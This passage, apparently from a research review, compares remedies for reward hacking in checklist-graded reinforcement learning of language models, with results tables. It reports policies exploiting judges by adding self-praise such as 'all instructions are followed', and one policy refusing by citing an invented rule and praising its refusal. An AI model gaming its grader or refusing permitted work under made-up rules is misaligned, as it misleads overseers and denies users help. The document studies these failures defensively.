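| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Question dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. On HealthBench-Hard, the smallest policy gained nothing from 50% dropout, and 60% dropout left the largest policy at 27.7, slightly worse than no dropout. With dropout, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 29.5% of the questions on ResearchQA by Claude's judgement, down from 37.3%.

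The medical gains could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% ordinary dropout. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 scored without dropout. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy's 1.9-point gain. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six published comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point margin is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary runs. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

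Dropout helps less when a developer monitors the run, because it mainly protects against training for too long. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5 on ResearchQA without dropout and at 69.8 with 50% dropout. On HealthBench-Hard, the peaks were 31.2 and 31.5. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would give a better policy than training with dropout to the end.

### Letting the judge reason first

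In March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether judges are harder to exploit if they reason before scoring. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's ratings, from 0 to 9, as the truth and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a rating immediately and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies.

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up exploiting it. Most reached the maximum reward while their reference scores fell. Larger judges (up to 14 billion parameters) delayed the fall and let the reference scores peak higher. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the fall.

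Adding a checklist didn't stop the policies from exploiting the judge either. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions for each request, the trained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with it rose slightly, from 87.8 to 89.7 (Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100). However, this judge saw the checklist but gave one overall rating, so the result may not apply to rewards that add up answers to separate questions.

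With reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Accuracy measured beforehand would not have predicted this, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did (85.9 against 87.8).

The rising scores did not reflect better responses. In all 100 examples the researchers read, the Llama-3.1-8B policy refused by citing an invented rule and praised its own refusal. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target this trick didn't help. On a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's responses over a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Reasoning judges had stopped the policy from exploiting errors that only the training judge made, but not errors that the reference judge also made.

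Even the higher reference scores depended on how the researchers trained the judges. Reasoning judges that hadn't first imitated GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning were exploited much like the others. Exploitation was also more severe with judges that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning than with those that averaged 200, and judges that averaged 982 gave the best results. Running the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy.

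### Checking that the evidence is there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether a judge's decision to give credit depends on the content a question asks for. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a question and asked GPT-5.5 to delete everything needed to satisfy it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases where it had credited the original, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. These figures may be somewhat high if GPT-5.5 left in some of the required content.

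In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. One evaluation question requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's reply only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives credit anyway.

MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each question: whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, a judge that detected that the reply contains no request for a location would give 0 for the second score, so the reply would get 0 for that question even if the first score was high. This still relies on the judge detecting the omission when prompted to check for it directly.

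The method also changes the questions' weights and wording between stages of training. It accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge's answers closer to a reference panel's on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed.

With Qwen3-4B as the policy, MetaRubric scored 13.02 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.22 points, and freezing the wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.28 without MetaRubric's changes. With the other two policies, MetaRubric beat Dr. GRPO by 0.62 and 0.74 points. Fan and Yoon ran each setting only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit a developer could get by changing the algorithm alone.

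### Asking about known tricks

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) report that their policy had begun adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. They added two questions to every checklist: whether the response is free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and whether its last sentence is complete.

They report that this fully solved the problem, but they give examples rather than counts of how often self-praise appeared. The remedy takes little effort and targets a serious fault, since self-praise did the most damage of the four biases in the CHERRL experiments. But it covers only tricks that developers already know about, and it relies on the same judge that rewarded the self-praise to answer the new question.

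The reward formula probably made the added questions more effective. A response received a reward of 1 if it passed every question and 0 otherwise, so a policy lost the whole reward if the judge detected the self-praise. With an equally weighted average of ten questions, it would have lost only a tenth. On the AdvancedIF test, 58.1% of responses met every requirement after training with the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of questions passed. That test also gives no partial credit, so it favours a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

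He and colleagues also trained the judge itself on experts' answers to checklist questions. This raised its agreement with experts from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. They found the trained judge harder to exploit, but again they support this only with examples. The complete method, with both the trained judge and the added questions, raised the policy's score from 51.4% to 58.1%. It is unknown how much of this gain came from reducing exploitation.

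### Attacking the checklist before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a checklist before the policy learns to exploit them. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the checklist only tests whether the reply names Paris. A reply that places Paris in Asia would still get full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce RubricArmor, which searches for such gaps and repairs them.

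In each of up to seven rounds, an attacker language model writes a response that has a serious defect but should still satisfy every question. The usual judge checks that the response gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect matters. A repair model then rewrites the checklist. The program accepts the new version only if the defective response now fails at least one question and a reviewing model approves the changes.

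On nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better, repaired checklists picked that response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for checklists written directly from the request. The number of questions hardly changed, so the improvement came from better questions, not longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out flawed responses, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects.

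The repaired checklists also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons after training, though the advantage varied. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.3% with repaired checklists and 18.2% with direct ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the scores were 42.4% and 41.7%.

The evidence that these gains reflect less reward hacking is only indirect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that their policies led on every measure that adjusts for length or style, which suggests that the policies weren't winning through padding. An attacker may still miss tricks in seven rounds that a policy finds over a long training run. The repair may also penalise good responses if the model that confirms defects is wrong.

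### Separating excellent responses from good ones

As a policy improves, most of its responses satisfy the easy questions, and the reward depends on how well the checklist distinguishes among the best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why errors there matter most. If training maximises the reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is a policy with

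probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means harder optimisation.

Suppose the quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The trained policy then draws 63% of its responses from the starting model's top 10% by reward. If the reward equals true quality, the policy's average quality is 0.90. If the reward ranks the best 40% of responses in reverse order, the average drops to 0.69. If it reverses the worst 40% instead, the average stays at 0.90 because the policy almost never writes those responses.

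The researchers gave GPT-4.1 two responses to the same prompt and had it turn their differences into new or improved questions that could separate strong responses. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a question about whether the reply says urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Each further round uses the two responses that score highest on the current checklist.

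The table shows how often the trained policies beat Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model built from the same base model. The last column shows how often the checklist agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong responses was better. Ties counted as wrong, so these figures can fall below 50%.

| Responses used to improve the checklist | General chat | Health | Finance | Agreement on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
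| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs, from a wider range of models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

Better examples produced better policies. Using a wider range of models helped in all three fields even though agreement on strong pairs fell slightly, so agreement on those pairs can't fully explain the gains. GPT-4.1 both wrote the questions and chose the winners, which may inflate the win rates. Scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the questions.

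In longer runs, policies trained on the original checklists peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined checklists still declined, but much later. The refinements could also encourage padding. The most common type of change, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement, while only 6.6% of changes added penalties or prohibitions.

### Updating the questions during training

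A checklist written before training can't cover every behavior the policy will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds questions at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It turns the differences into new questions and removes duplicates, leaving about eight to add to the original human-written checklist.

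The paper also derives a limit on the harm done by missing questions. If the judge makes no errors, the gap between the policy's actual update and the one a complete checklist would produce is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing questions. Adding a valid question lowers that limit, but the result doesn't cover adding wrong questions.

The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The universal requirements are fixed questions, taken from RLCF, that the researchers added to every checklist.

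| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written checklist | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Checklist and universal requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Checklist and new questions, compared with the starting policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Checklist and new questions, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

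The ordinary checklist raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but none of that gain remained after adjusting for length. New questions added up to 8.6 points to the unadjusted score and 2.4 to 3.5 points to the adjusted one. The universal requirements added 2.3 points to the adjusted score without any comparisons during training. The new questions had a clearer advantage over the universal requirements on Arena-Hard. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure exploitation separately, so some of the improvement may come from better coverage of what users want.

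Other methods also train the model that writes the questions. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates this model alongside the policy at each step, aiming for finer distinctions as responses improve. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains it on pairs of responses that the current reward fails to separate. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving questions for a research agent because a fixed checklist can't adapt when the agent finds new evidence or tries new behaviour.

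MetaRubric's final checklist of questions may be of little use on its own. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with that checklist, it scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model and 10.56 with ordinary GRPO. They conclude that the sequence of updates matters because each version of the checklist suits the policy's errors at that stage. But the rest of the method may have produced much of the gain.

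Changing the questions also makes the training reward harder to interpret, since a drop could come from either a worse policy or a stricter checklist. A developer still needs a fixed set of questions and prompts to measure progress.

### How do the remedies compare?

The figures below come from different policies, judges and tests, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a better remedy.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Cost |
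|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the reference judge's peak | Training for too long | ResearchQA: 67.5 at the peak, against an average of 50.4 late in training | Regular checks by a stronger judge |
| Dropping 50% of questions | Tricks that rely on a fixed checklist | Late in training, ResearchQA 50.4 to 57.4 and HealthBench-Hard 28.2 to 30.1 | No extra judge calls |
| Dropping similar questions together | Near-duplicates that keep rewarding a trick | 0.8 to 2.8 points above ordinary dropout | Grouping the questions once |
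| Reasoning judges | Errors that only the training judge makes | Reference scores kept rising, but partly because the policy fooled the reference judge | As many GPUs as training the policy |
| Evidence checks and revised questions | Credit for missing content | HealthBench-Hard accuracy 10.6 to 13.0; another algorithm reached 13.3 | Three scores per question, plus revisions between stages |
| Questions about self-praise | Known tricks for misleading the judge | Examples only | Two more questions per checklist |
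| Training the judge on experts' answers | Judge errors | Agreement with experts (F1) 0.515 to 0.728 | Expert answers for thousands of prompts |
| Attacking and repairing checklists | Missing or vague questions | Correct choice between two responses 70.1% to 77.1% | Up to seven rounds of model calls per checklist |
| Comparing excellent responses | Ties and errors among the best responses | Health win rate 21.7% to 34.4%; later decline | Several strong models' responses to each prompt |
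| Adding questions during training | Faults that appear as the policy changes | Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 28.0% to between 30.4% and 31.5% | Eight comparisons per prompt at every step |
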